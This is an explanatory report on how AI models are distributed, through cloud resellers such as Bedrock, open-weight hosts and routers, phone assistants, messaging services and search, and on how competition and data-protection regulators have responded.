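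AWS explains that Bedrock can have several layers of protection: the model's own training, the developer's policy and AWS's checks. These layers can also block legitimate work, because they cannot distinguish a criminal from a police analyst reading threatening messages. Customers can add their own filters, so even two applications on Bedrock may treat the same question differently.

Features also differ. Claude on Bedrock follows AWS's release schedule, while Anthropic usually adds new features to Claude Platform on AWS on the same day as its own API. On Foundry, the Azure-hosted version of Claude lacks Anthropic's code execution tool and has only the basic versions of web search and web fetching. An agent that relies on code execution would work on the Anthropic-hosted version but return an error on the Azure-hosted one.

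Access rules can also limit which models a customer gets. Bedrock customers must pass a verification check to use Claude Mythos 5.1 but not Claude Fable 5.1, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Amazon Bedrock (bedrock-mantle)*.

Claude Platform on AWS, Bedrock and Anthropic's direct API have separate pools of computing capacity, so a customer who uses more than one can switch when one is overloaded. Switching doesn't help if Anthropic withdraws the model from all of its channels.

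### What competition authorities found

Amazon, Google and Microsoft all supply computing to AI developers, invest in them, resell their models and build competing ones. A cloud company could use one of these businesses to gain an advantage in another. For example, it could give its own model better placement in its marketplace, or favour a developer it owns shares in when computing capacity is scarce.

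The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) began studying foundation models in 2023. Its first report, published that September, proposed principles for a healthy market, including continuing access to computing and customers' freedom to switch models or use several. In an April 2024 update, the CMA counted more than 90 partnerships and investments involving the same six companies: Google, Apple, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia.

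The CMA identified three risks. Companies that control computing and other essential inputs could restrict rivals' access to them. Companies with strong positions in existing markets could steer customers towards particular models. Partnerships between the leading companies could strengthen the power they already had. These were warnings, not findings that anyone had broken the law.

The CMA also examined individual partnerships under merger law. In 2024 it decided that it could not investigate Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic further because they did not meet the legal tests. In March 2025 it reached a similar result on Microsoft and OpenAI, finding that Microsoft had influence over OpenAI but had not gained control of it. These decisions settled only whether merger law applied, so they did not establish that the partnerships were harmless to competition.

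In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered Alphabet (Google's parent company), Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to provide information about their partnerships. In January 2025, FTC staff published a report on the partnerships between Microsoft and OpenAI, Amazon and Anthropic, and Google and Anthropic. The investments gave the cloud companies financial rights, such as shares in revenue, and in some cases consultation or exclusivity rights. The developers agreed to spend much of the money they received on their investors' cloud services.

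FTC staff said the partnerships could make it harder for other companies to get computing capacity and skilled engineers, make it more expensive for the developers to change clouds, and give the cloud companies sensitive technical and business information that their competitors lacked. The staff did not show that these effects had happened. Their description of the contracts is stronger evidence than company announcements because they had the power to demand confidential documents.

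Anthropic has since acknowledged some of the same risks in a confidential share prospectus, which Reuters described in *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (September 2026). Amazon and Google, which brought in nearly half of Anthropic's 2025 sales, also invest in the company, supply its computing and compete with it. Anthropic warned that relying on so few partners could create conflicts of interest and affect its access to computing. The cloud companies can also see its prices and commercial terms, which could influence how much capacity they give it and how hard they sell its models. Companies have to list possible risks for investors, so the warning doesn't show that Amazon or Google has acted this way. But it confirms that the FTC staff's concern about sensitive information applies to a reseller.

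The companies reply that resale gives customers more choice. Ruba Borno, who runs AWS's partner sales, told Haranas that Bedrock had over a hundred models and that no single model suited every job. Millward (2026) reported in *Amazon Q3 Earnings* that Jassy expects most customers to use several models, and many to combine them in one application. Anthropic argues in its prospectus that the cloud companies' sales networks let it reach customers on a scale that a single company would struggle to match.

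The end of exclusivity supports this reply. Before April 2026, an AWS customer who wanted OpenAI's leading models had to go to OpenAI or Microsoft. Now the customer can compare them with Claude on Bedrock. But this doesn't necessarily make it easier to choose another cloud. Jassy has described how customers who run models near their data go on to buy more computing, storage and networking from AWS. A better selection of models on Bedrock also gives them less reason to leave.

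The developers also still depend on the cloud companies that resell their models. In 2026 AWS announced a $50 billion investment in OpenAI, and Anthropic committed $100 billion to secure AWS capacity. Amazon now has a stake in both leading developers whose models it sells side by side.

Public figures aren't enough to tell whether AWS treats model developers equally. Amazon reported in October 2026 that the number of tokens (the small pieces of text that models process) handled by Bedrock had grown nearly 17-fold in a year, but it gave no breakdown by developer. To test for favouritism, an authority would need each developer's share of Bedrock's traffic and capacity, and the terms on which AWS sells that developer's models.

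## 2023 to 2025: downloadable weights and independent hosts

A company can sell access to an open-weight model if it has the weights, enough computing power and a licence that allows it, whereas AWS needs Anthropic's agreement to sell Claude.

### LLaMA and Llama 2

Meta announced its LLaMA language models in February 2023 and offered the weights to researchers it approved case by case. About a week later, a member of the message board 4chan posted a torrent, a file that let people download the weights from one another's computers. Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* described this as the first leak of a major technology company's proprietary AI model. CyberScoop reported that someone proposed adding the torrent link to a Meta research page on the code-sharing site GitHub.

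Meta sent takedown requests, but a torrent has no central copy to remove. The company knew which researchers it had approved, but not who else had the model. Its terms now mainly restricted people who chose to follow them. *Runaway LLaMA* gives the example of Stanford researchers who trained Alpaca, a version of LLaMA that follows instructions, and held back its weights while they discussed releasing them with Meta.

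In July 2023 Meta released Llama 2 to the public under its own licence. Businesses could use the model for free, but companies with more than 700 million monthly users needed Meta's permission, and nobody could use the model's output to improve a competing language model. Meta announced several channels at launch, including Microsoft's Azure, AWS and Hugging Face. Others could pass the weights on without telling Meta if they included the licence, so Meta could not be sure of knowing who the later distributors were.

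### How weights spread

Most open-weight models are first published on Hugging Face, the main hub for sharing weights. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) examined 2 million models there. Each has a public record that includes its author, creation date, number of downloads and tags.

Other people then post copies and variants. One user might fine-tune a model, training it further on a smaller set of examples, such as medical notes. Another might compress it to fit on a laptop. Each variant has its own page and download count, and it isn't always clear which model it came from. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) drew on Hugging Face's entire download history, but still used manually collected information to trace how models descended from one another.

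An independent host can start from the original weights or from a variant. A router, such as OpenRouter, is another company between the host and the customer, and it often chooses the host by price or availability.

Suppose the company that makes the hospital's record-keeping software uses a router. The hospital pays that company, which pays the router, which pays a host. The host might be running a compressed copy of the model that a stranger posted on Hugging Face. The model's developer uploaded the original weights, but its only connection to these companies is the licence.

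### DeepSeek-R1

The Chinese company DeepSeek used several of these routes to release R1, a model that reasons through a problem before answering. On 20 January 2025 it published the weights under the MIT licence, made R1 available on its website and API, and released six smaller models based on it. OpenRouter's *DeepSeek* (2025) shows that the router created its R1 listing that day. Microsoft soon added R1 to its own cloud catalogue.

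The table compares the main ways to use R1 in 2025.

| Route | Where prompts go | Who has to explain how it handles users' data | What limits the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's app or website | Servers in China | DeepSeek | R1's training and DeepSeek's filters |
| Another company's app built on DeepSeek's API | The app company, then servers in China | The app company | R1's training and any filters that DeepSeek or the app company adds |
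| An app that uses R1 on Microsoft's cloud | The app company, then Microsoft's servers | The app company | R1's training and Microsoft's filter, which customers can turn off |
| R1 on an organisation's own machines | The organisation's machines | The organisation | R1's training, unless someone has altered the weights |

In its February 2025 privacy policy, DeepSeek (2025) names a company in Hangzhou as the controller of users' data and says it stores the data in China. Its policy from a year later (DeepSeek, 2026) names the same company.

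The 2025 policy does not cover people who use another company's app built on the API. If the hospital's software company used that API, doctors' questions would go to China, but the hospital would have to learn this from the software company. The Czech cyber security agency, NÚKIB, cautioned in its *Warning Regarding Certain Products of the Company DeepSeek* (2025) that customers may not realise that an app uses DeepSeek.

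As VentureBeat pointed out, data does not go to China if someone runs the weights locally or on machines in the United States. The data is also not exposed by DeepSeek's security failures. Days after R1's launch, security analysts found an unprotected DeepSeek database with more than a million lines of logs, including chat histories and secret keys. The database belonged to DeepSeek's web service, so it would not have held data from a hospital running R1 on its own machines.

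A conversation in DeepSeek's app can fall under both European and Chinese law. The Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection (2025) concluded that the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, applied because DeepSeek offered the app to users in Germany with a description in German. DeepSeek had told Italy's regulator that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. NÚKIB was concerned about Chinese law, including a 2017 law that requires organisations to support national intelligence work. An American host does not come under that law just because it runs weights from China, but it has to follow American law, including HIPAA if it handles patient data.

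Filtering is hard to separate from the model. According to *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026), software on DeepSeek's servers monitors prompts and answers in the company's app and may interrupt or overwrite a reply about a subject such as the 1989 Tiananmen protests. Someone who downloads R1's weights doesn't get that software but still gets whatever the model learned in training.

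For *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) collected questions about subjects that are politically sensitive in China, removed any that at least one of three other models flagged as unsafe, and kept the roughly 10,030 that R1 censored. R1 gave a stock answer favourable to China to 97.3% of these questions and refused the rest, skipping its usual reasoning in both cases. The censorship persists when people run the model privately. Because the researchers kept only questions that R1 censored, these percentages show what form the censorship takes but not how often it occurs.

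CAISI, a US government centre that evaluates AI, found that a newer DeepSeek model, V3.1, repeated misleading Chinese government narratives in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones. American models did so in 2 to 3% of answers, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. The US government has an interest in this result, and the Commerce Secretary presented the evaluation as proof of American dominance.

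In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) asked Chinese and other models 145 political questions. The Chinese models refused more often and gave shorter, less accurate answers. The gap narrowed on less sensitive questions, which suggests that weaker technology alone doesn't explain it, but Pan and Xu caution that they did not establish that Chinese regulation caused it.

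The name "R1" can also refer to quite different models. DeepSeek's smaller versions are Qwen and Llama models that it trained to imitate R1. Fortune (2025) tried one on a MacBook, because the full model is too large for an ordinary laptop, and it answered questions about the Tiananmen massacre and the repression of Uyghurs. Independent groups have altered the full model's weights to change how it handles political questions. A host that advertises R1 might therefore be selling a model that answers these questions quite differently from DeepSeek's app.

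### What the measures against DeepSeek reached

Italy acted first, on 30 January 2025, when its data protection authority ordered two DeepSeek companies to stop processing Italian users' data (Garante privacy, *Intelligenza artificiale*, 2025). The app had already disappeared from Italian app stores, but the regulator had found that the website still worked (datenschutz notizen), so an order covering only app downloads would have missed it.

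South Korea's restriction was narrower. DeepSeek suspended new downloads of its app there on 15 February, on the privacy regulator's recommendation. Existing users could keep using the app, and the website stayed open, according to The Korea Times' *Korean DeepSeek users' data sent to ByteDance* (2025).

The Korean regulator also found that DeepSeek had sent users' prompts to Volcano, a cloud company affiliated with TikTok's owner, ByteDance. DeepSeek said it used Volcano to improve security and the user experience, but the regulator considered the transfer of prompts unnecessary. DeepSeek blocked the transfers from 10 April, according to Radio Free Asia's *China's DeepSeek transferred South Korean user info overseas* (2025). The block protected people who already had the app, whom the download ban had not covered. Downloads resumed on 28 April with a revised privacy policy, according to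 The Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months*.

In Germany, the Berlin commissioner asked DeepSeek on 6 May to stop transferring data to China unlawfully or withdraw its apps. When DeepSeek did not comply, the commissioner reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content on 27 June. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, the two companies had to review the notice and decide whether to block the app. The notice concerned their app stores, so it did not affect DeepSeek's website.

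The Czech measure distinguished most clearly between channels. On 9 July NÚKIB issued a warning about DeepSeek's apps, websites and APIs on devices that connect to important government and infrastructure systems. The warning exempted DeepSeek's open models that an organisation ran locally with no connection to DeepSeek's servers. The Czech government then banned DeepSeek's products in state administration, according to the Associated Press' *The Czech Republic bans DeepSeek in state administration over cybersecurity concerns* (2025).

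None of these four measures stopped people from downloading R1's weights or using them through another host. This makes sense if the concern is the transfer of personal data to China. It would make less sense if the concern were political censorship, because much of that is built into the weights. NÚKIB also discussed censorship but said it was not part of the justification for its warning.

### Why hosts give different answers

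Two hosts that start with the same weights can sell noticeably different services. One common reason is quantization, which means storing the weights at lower numerical precision. R1's 671 billion weights take up about 671 gigabytes at 8 bits each and about 336 gigabytes at 4 bits. The 4-bit version can run on cheaper hardware, but rounding the weights can change the answers. The Index's criteria include a question about quantization.

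Hosts also choose settings such as temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks each word. They can also limit how much text a customer may submit. OpenRouter's R1 listing gave a limit of 16,000 tokens, although DeepSeek designed the model to handle 128,000. A long patient record that fitted on one host might be too long for another.

The software that runs the model can matter even more. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes an engineer's attempt to run Kimi K2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on vLLM, a free program for serving models. The test used about 4,000 requests, some of which should have led the model to call a tool such as a search engine. Moonshot's own API produced 1,286 valid tool calls, while the released model on vLLM produced 218.

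The engineer found three faults in how vLLM and Kimi K2's formatting instructions worked together:

- vLLM left out the marker that tells the model to begin its reply, so the model often carried on the user's text.
- It converted empty messages into a format that the instructions could not handle, which put stray code into the prompt.
- It discarded some otherwise valid tool calls because their labels did not follow the expected pattern.

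Fixes raised the number of valid calls to about 1,000, but more than 300 still failed. Some of these were calls to tools that the customer had not offered. Moonshot's API prevents this with a component called the Enforcer, and vLLM had no equivalent. So a host could run the exact weights Moonshot released and still deliver a less reliable product than Moonshot's.

### Testing hosts against the weights

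With an open-weight model, an outsider can check a host by running the published weights and comparing the answers with the host's. Because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time, *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compares sets of answers instead of single ones.

The test collects several answers to each prompt from the reference weights and from the host. It scores how similar two answers are by counting the positions at which they have the same character. It then adds the average similarity within the reference set to the average within the host's set, and subtracts twice the average similarity between the two sets.

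Suppose two reference answers match in 12 places on average, and so do two of the host's answers, but a reference answer and a host's answer match in only 9. The result is 12 + 12 − 2 × 9 = 6. If both sets of answers came from the same model, the result should be close to zero. To measure how far it can differ from zero by chance, the researchers repeatedly drew both sets from the reference model and recalculated the result.

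In simulations with ten answers per prompt, the test detected changes such as quantization and watermarking (adding hidden patterns that identify text as a model's) with a median success rate of 77.4%. It was much worse at distinguishing 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones.

In summer 2024 the researchers applied the test to 31 endpoints, each one model at one host, covering four Llama models and nine companies. They tested every endpoint with 25 prompts asking the model to continue a Wikipedia passage, and also tested the smaller models on coding and general instructions. They compared each endpoint with both the full-precision and the 16-bit weights and counted it as different only if it matched neither.

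Eleven of the 31 endpoints differed from Meta's weights: all four of Perplexity's, three of Amazon Bedrock's four, two of Groq's four, and one each from Fireworks and Replicate. Microsoft's Azure and Together AI were among the hosts whose endpoints all passed. Perplexity's version of one small Llama model was about as far from Meta's weights as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo was.

These results don't show that the 11 endpoints were worse. Larger differences tended to go with larger gaps in coding accuracy, but the relationship was moderate. The results also don't show why the endpoints differed. A host might have added a watermark or set a parameter wrongly, for example.

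A host that passes may still have changed the model. Together AI openly said that it quantized models, but all its endpoints passed. Percy Liang, one of the researchers, co-founded Together AI. The paper discloses this and says that the researchers did not share the work with any of the tested companies before publication. The method and data are public and each audit cost less than a dollar, so others can check the result. Hosts may well have changed their services since 2024.

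*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) used the same test on "shadow APIs", unofficial resellers that claim to offer well-known models. The study covered three resellers and eight model configurations. At one reseller, the supposed GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 gave statistically different answers from OpenAI's on mathematics and science questions. A separate fingerprinting method, which tries to identify a model from its replies, also found deviations. Because these models are closed, the researchers had to use the official service as their reference, whereas Gao and colleagues could run Llama's weights themselves.

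### Developers check their hosts

Moonshot AI has built tests for companies that host its models. The company explained in *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* that Kimi K2's performance varied between hosts and that customers had no easy way to check it. The verifier sends a host a standard set of prompts. According to EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, it then compares when the model makes tool calls, and what they contain, with the results from Moonshot's own API.

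Moonshot AI released a broader set of six checks with its K2.6 model and describes them in *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*. Customers had reported odd benchmark scores, and Moonshot traced many of them to wrong settings. But when it tested a range of hosts, it found widespread differences between their APIs and its own.

The checks cover settings, reading text in images, questions about pictures, long mathematical answers, tool calls and coding. Moonshot included the long answers because damage from quantization may not show up in short tests. Running all the checks in sequence took about 15 hours on two servers with eight graphics processors each, which is much more work than one of Gao and colleagues' audits. Moonshot also gives hosts early access to new models so they can fix problems before customers encounter them.

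Moonshot knows better than anyone how its models should behave, but it also competes with the hosts it tests, and poor results for those hosts could send customers to Moonshot's API. The company promised a public leaderboard of hosts, but the announcement gives scores only for Moonshot's own service.

Moonshot's choice of reference also makes its results harder to interpret. Gao and colleagues compared hosts with the published weights, while Moonshot compares them with an API that has extra software, including the Enforcer. A host could therefore fail Moonshot's test while running the published weights correctly. Moonshot's comparison may still be more useful to a customer who only wants reliable tool calls.

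### Downloads and tokens

Researchers usually use Hugging Face download counts to estimate which open-weight models are popular. But one download can lead to millions of queries, while an automated test system might download the same model every night and use it for a few minutes. The counts also omit copies that people share by torrent or over a company's internal network.

*Economies of Open Intelligence* avoided some of these problems by using Hugging Face's internal records, which go back to June 2020, and removing duplicate downloads. It found that Chinese open models seemed to be pulling ahead of American ones in reach. But, as Stanford HAI points out, no central source can show how far open models have spread, because people can run them on any suitable machine.

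NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported in September 2025 that downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen by nearly 1,000% since January. That figure depends on its starting point, because DeepSeek was only just becoming widely known in January, when it released R1.

Comparing models at the same age avoids this problem. According to NIST, Kimi K2 Thinking had 10% as many Hugging Face downloads a month after its release as R1 had at the same age, and less than 5% as many as OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss. These figures imply that gpt-oss had more than twice as many first-month downloads as R1. But the smaller version of gpt-oss runs on a good laptop, while R1 needs a powerful server, so a typical R1 download may serve many more people.

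Routers can measure use more directly because they count the tokens that pass through them. *The ATOM Report* (2026) combines monthly download figures from Hugging Face with OpenRouter's data on the ten open models that handled the most tokens each month. The OpenRouter data exclude models below the top ten, however heavily they are used, and any traffic that doesn't pass through OpenRouter. If the hospital contracted directly with a host, its doctors' questions would not appear in OpenRouter's figures.

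## 2024 to 2026: phones, messaging services and office software

The phone maker, rather than the user, usually chooses the model behind a phone's built-in assistant and the company that runs the model. It also puts its own name on the answers. Companies whose search pages show a written summary above the links, or whose word processors offer to draft a letter, do the same. On a messaging service, people can pick a chatbot to write to, but only from those the service's owner allows.

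### Siri and Gemini

Apple has connected its voice assistant, Siri, to outside models in two ways. In June 2024 it announced that Siri would pass some questions to ChatGPT. By default Siri asked for permission first, so users knew when a question was going to OpenAI.

Apple's later arrangement, with Google, is less visible. The companies announced a multi-year collaboration on 12 January 2026, and Apple presented a rebuilt assistant, Siri AI, on 8 June. *Apple's AI Reboot*, by aicentral, reports that Apple's press release credited its own "Apple Foundation Models" and mentioned neither Google nor Gemini. Google's branding does not appear in the assistant either.

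Apple also tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic but chose Google mainly on price, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in AppleInsider.ru's *Apple рассказала, как работает новая Siri с Gemini в iOS 27*. Bloomberg put the price at about $1 billion a year, which neither Apple nor Google has confirmed. Even if correct, the figure would not show how many questions people ask.

Suppose a doctor at the hospital asks Siri on an iPhone whether two drugs conflict. AppleInsider.ru describes the steps, based on a briefing that Apple gave journalists. Models on the phone turn the speech into text. Software that Apple calls the orchestrator then works out what the request needs, such as an action in another app, the doctor's own files or whatever is on the screen. The phone handles simple requests itself and sends harder ones to Private Cloud Compute, Apple's system for running models on servers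 without keeping users' data. The largest model runs on Nvidia chips in Google's cloud, but under Private Cloud Compute's rules.

Accounts differ on whether that largest model is Gemini. Apple's software chief, Craig Federighi, told the journalists that Apple uses neither the Gemini app nor the models that Google runs for its customers. "The amount of Google Assistant we use is none," he said (MacDailyNews, *New Apple Foundation Models contain 'none' of Google's Gemini Assistant*, 2026). Android Central's *Siri's biggest upgrade in years comes with help from Gemini* reports that Apple says it trained the models itself and refined them using Gemini. But *Apple rebuilds Siri on Google AI and Nvidia chips at WWDC* (Stan, 2026) and aicentral describe a custom Gemini model that answers users' requests.

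If Siri runs a version of Gemini, it is a distribution channel for Gemini, and probably a large one. If it runs an Apple model trained using Gemini, it offers access to a different model, just as DeepSeek's smaller versions of R1 are really Qwen and Llama models.

Apple's privacy promises also affect who could measure this use. The company told journalists that requests to Private Cloud Compute exist only while the servers process them, that nobody else, including Apple, can read them, and that independent researchers can check this. According to aicentral, Apple removes the link to a user's Apple ID before a request reaches Google's cloud, and the contract forbids Google from training on the requests.

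The user's own copy lasts longer, because the Siri app keeps past conversations and syncs them through iCloud. If Siri gave the doctor bad advice, that copy might be the only record of it. This is good for patients' privacy, but it probably means that Google gets little usage data from Siri and that an investigator would have no company logs to request.

### Search pages and office software

Search companies decide when to show an AI-written answer on a search page. Google calls its answers AI Overviews, and someone who only wanted a list of websites may read one without choosing to use a model. According to Vermeulen and Lemoine's *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (2026), the research group AlgorithmWatch is investigating whether the overviews take readers away from news sites.

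In office software, the employer also influences which model people use. Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in programs such as Word and Excel, at first relied on OpenAI's models. In September 2025 Microsoft added Claude to parts of it. An organisation's administrators had to switch Claude on, and requests to it went outside Microsoft's systems, where Anthropic hosted the model. A hospital secretary might therefore have used Claude because a manager decided to allow it, without having an Anthropic account. A total for Copilot users would combine people who used different developers' models.

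### The Google search case

An assistant that comes with a phone has an advantage because many people never look for another. Judge Amit Mehta considered this kind of advantage in the US government's case against Google, and ruled in August 2024 that the company had illegally maintained a monopoly in search through exclusive distribution agreements, including one with Apple.

According to the US Department of Justice, Mehta's remedies ruling of 2 September 2025 barred Google from exclusive contracts to distribute the Chrome browser, Google Assistant and the Gemini app, as well as Google Search.

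Picker (2025), in *Antitrust*, reproduces the terms that the court ruled out. Google cannot require a phone maker to install Gemini in order to offer Google's app store. It may share revenue with the company for installing Gemini, but it cannot make that payment depend on the company also installing Google Search or keeping Gemini installed for more than a year. It also cannot stop the company from installing ChatGPT or another rival alongside Gemini.

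Mehta issued the final judgment on 5 December 2025, and its framework lasts six years, according to Winston & Strawn's *Antitrust Remedies in United States v. Google* (2025). The judgment does not require Google to sell Chrome or Android, and Google may still pay for default placement.

Both sides appealed. Google argues that it won through quality and hard work, and that nobody has shown that its partners would have chosen a rival without the disputed agreements. It also points out in its filing that Apple was free to promote other search engines, according to MacRumors' *Google Appeals Antitrust Ruling, Says Apple Chose Its Search Engine* (2026). But it is hard to tell what Apple would have chosen on quality alone, because Google was paying it billions of dollars a year.

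The government wants the appeals court to keep the monopoly finding but stop Google from sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others (MediaPost, *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court*, 2026). The states that joined the case also want a ban on payments for default placement, arguing that Google could otherwise buy future defaults with money it made from illegal conduct (Dreid, *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*, 2026). The one-year limit lets rival assistants compete for placement more often, but they still have to match what Google can pay.

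AI companies may also gain from another part of the judgment, which requires Google to share some search data with competitors. Google wants to exclude AI companies such as OpenAI, arguing that generative AI products did not exist in the period covered by the government's complaint and have succeeded without Google's help.

By May 2026 Google had not been required to hand over any data, because a technical committee was still working out the terms. Koenig (2026) reports in *Google Search Judge 'Increasingly Concerned' By Fix Delays* that Mehta was worried about the delays by the end of October. Perlman (2026) reports in *DC Circ. Tees Up Google, Meta Cases For January Arguments* that the appeals court will hear arguments in January 2027.

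A ban on paying for defaults would stop Google's payments to Apple for search placement on the iPhone, but it might not affect Apple's Siri deal. In that deal, Apple reportedly pays Google for technology and puts its own name on the result.

### WhatsApp and rival chatbots

An AI company can offer a chatbot on WhatsApp, Meta's messaging service, through the tools that Meta provides for businesses. When a user writes to the chatbot's account, WhatsApp delivers the message to the AI company, which sends back its model's answer. The AI company runs the model and sees the conversation, but Meta, which has its own assistant, Meta AI, can block the chatbot.

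In October 2025, Meta changed its WhatsApp terms to bar companies from its business tools if AI was the main service they offered. The new terms applied immediately to AI companies new to WhatsApp, and from 15 January 2026 to those already there, according to Verdict's *EC signals interim measures over Meta’s WhatsApp AI restrictions*. Other businesses could still use AI for support, so a hospital could run an automated assistant that answered patients' questions about appointments, but OpenAI could not offer ChatGPT on WhatsApp.

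Italy's competition authority opened an investigation of Meta in July 2025. That December it ordered Meta to suspend the new terms while the investigation continued. On 4 December the European Commission opened a case covering the rest of the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway).

In February 2026 the Commission sent Meta its preliminary objections. It considered WhatsApp an important way for AI assistants to reach consumers, and feared that excluding rivals from it would do lasting damage, especially to smaller companies. Meta replied that people could find chatbots in app stores, on websites and on their devices, and that the Commission was wrong to treat WhatsApp's business tools as "a key distribution channel", according to AFP's *EU warns Meta it must open up WhatsApp to rival AI chatbots*.

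Meta then offered to restore rivals' access for a fee. The Commission's competition chief, Teresa Ribera, said the fee was too high for competitors to sustain. On 9 June 2026 the Commission ordered Meta to restore access on the old terms until the investigation ends or until June 2029, whichever comes first. Meta had five days to comply (Stan, 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp AI rival access in 5 days*) and faces fines of up to 10% of its annual revenue if it does not.

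Meta said it would appeal. It objected that OpenAI and other very large companies would get free use of a product that many European businesses pay for (Chan, 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*). In its full decision, published in October, the Commission rejected Meta's arguments that rivals did not need WhatsApp, that technical pressures justified excluding them and that the fee gave them meaningful access (MLex, *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*). The order is temporary, and the Commission has not yet decided whether Meta broke the law.

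Meta's argument about alternatives is more convincing for ChatGPT, which has its own famous app, than for a little-known new company's chatbot. The best test would be to compare how many people used each chatbot through WhatsApp with how many used it through its own app or website. A company that got most of its users from WhatsApp could hardly replace them just by being listed in an app store.

### What the EU's user counts measure

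The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires search engines and online platforms, such as social networks, to publish at least every six months how many people in the EU use them in an average month. The European Commission can designate those with 45 million or more users as "very large", which brings extra duties such as risk assessments and independent audits.

A search engine company has to count the people who submit a query and see the results. The European Commission's *Questions and Answers on identification and counting of active recipients* (2023) explains that the company should count each person once where possible, even if they use several devices, but that the law does not authorize it to track people for this purpose. The company may leave out bots it can identify. This guidance is not legally binding.

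For ChatGPT, OpenAI publishes a figure only for the search features. A doctor in Lyon who searches the web with ChatGPT 200 times a month counts once, and so does a colleague who searches only once. Someone who only asks ChatGPT to reword a letter isn't counted if it answers without searching, and neither is someone whose medical software uses an OpenAI model through the API.

The published number of ChatGPT search users has grown quickly. OpenAI reported an average of 41.3 million monthly users for the six months to March 2025, according to Search Engine Land, and 159.1 million for the six months to March 2026, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU*. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* gives about 185.6 million for the six months to 30 September 2026. Some of the growth may reflect a change in the product rather than new users,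 because existing users would enter the count if ChatGPT started searching the web for questions it used to answer without searching.

The table compares OpenAI's latest figure with figures from the European Commission's list of designated services, which relies on the companies' own numbers, and from DuckDuckGo's *Digital Services Act (EU 2022/2065)*. DuckDuckGo, a smaller search company, reports its chatbot service, Duck.ai, separately.

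| Service | Average monthly users in the EU | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Google Search | 364 million | All search users, whether or not they saw an AI-written answer |
| ChatGPT search | 185.6 million | People who used ChatGPT's web search |
| Bing | 119 million | All search users |
| WhatsApp | 51.7 million | Users of Channels, a feature for public broadcasts |
| DuckDuckGo | 22.2 million | Search users, without Duck.ai |
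| Duck.ai | 0.6 million | Users of the chatbot service |

WhatsApp's figure of 51.7 million is misleading without its definition. WhatsApp has more than 3 billion users worldwide, but the Commission designated it on the basis of Channels alone, according to PPC Land (2026). The figure therefore does not measure how many Europeans could write to a chatbot on WhatsApp, or how many did.

The companies' worldwide figures are no easier to compare. In October 2025 OpenAI reported 800 million weekly ChatGPT users, while Google reported 650 million monthly users of the Gemini app. A weekly count leaves out people who use a service only once or twice a month, so the real gap was probably larger. In May 2025 Meta had announced a billion monthly users of Meta AI, but this total included people who used it inside Facebook, Instagram or WhatsApp, whereas Google's figure covered people who had chosen to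 open the Gemini app.

The European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026, and OpenAI must meet the extra duties that this brings by January 2027, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. ChatGPT was the first AI chatbot to receive the designation. The Commission called it a "hybrid service" that qualifies because it can search the web to answer questions, according to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*.

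It is uncertain how much of the rest of ChatGPT this covers. OpenAI must assess risks from the designated service and its "related systems", and Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that ordinary chat could count as a related system. They also note that search users are only part of ChatGPT's EU audience, which is presumably larger than 185.6 million.

The channel can also determine whether a chatbot has its own published user figure. A Commission source told Agence Europe that the conclusion about ChatGPT would have been different if it had been part of a social network, as Grok is part of X. The Commission is investigating Grok as part of its supervision of X. X's published figure of 115.1 million monthly users in the EU includes people who have never used Grok.

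None of these counts measures the use of a particular model. ChatGPT has run on a succession of models, and OpenAI's figure does not show how many people used each one. It also leaves out everyone who reaches the same models through Microsoft Foundry, Bedrock or another company's product. The figure is good evidence that ChatGPT search is a very large consumer channel in Europe, but it is not enough to calculate what share of a model's traffic passes through ChatGPT. OpenAI warns readers not to use the number for anything except DSA compliance.

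Designation may eventually produce more detail. Approved researchers will be able to request data from OpenAI to study the risks ChatGPT poses to society, such as effects on elections or children. Their requests could cover how often ChatGPT searches the web or which sources it cites. Progress may be slow, though. Germany's regulator had received eight requests under the same rules by the end of 2025, and applicants had withdrawn six of them, according to PPC Land.

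## 2024 to 2026: what regulators can ask about channels

The Digital Services Act makes companies count the users of a service, such as ChatGPT's web search. Another EU law, the AI Act, came into force in August 2024 and deals with the models behind such services. Since August 2025, it has required developers of general-purpose AI models to keep a file on each model that includes how they distribute it. The European Commission's AI Office can ask to see the file, but the developer does not have to publish it.

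### The duty to document distribution

The Act calls the company responsible for a model its "provider", which usually means the developer. Two of the provider's duties under Article 53, which RGPD's *Obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* reproduces, cover distribution. The provider must keep technical documentation that the AI Office and national authorities can request, and give information to downstream providers that plan to build the model into their own products.

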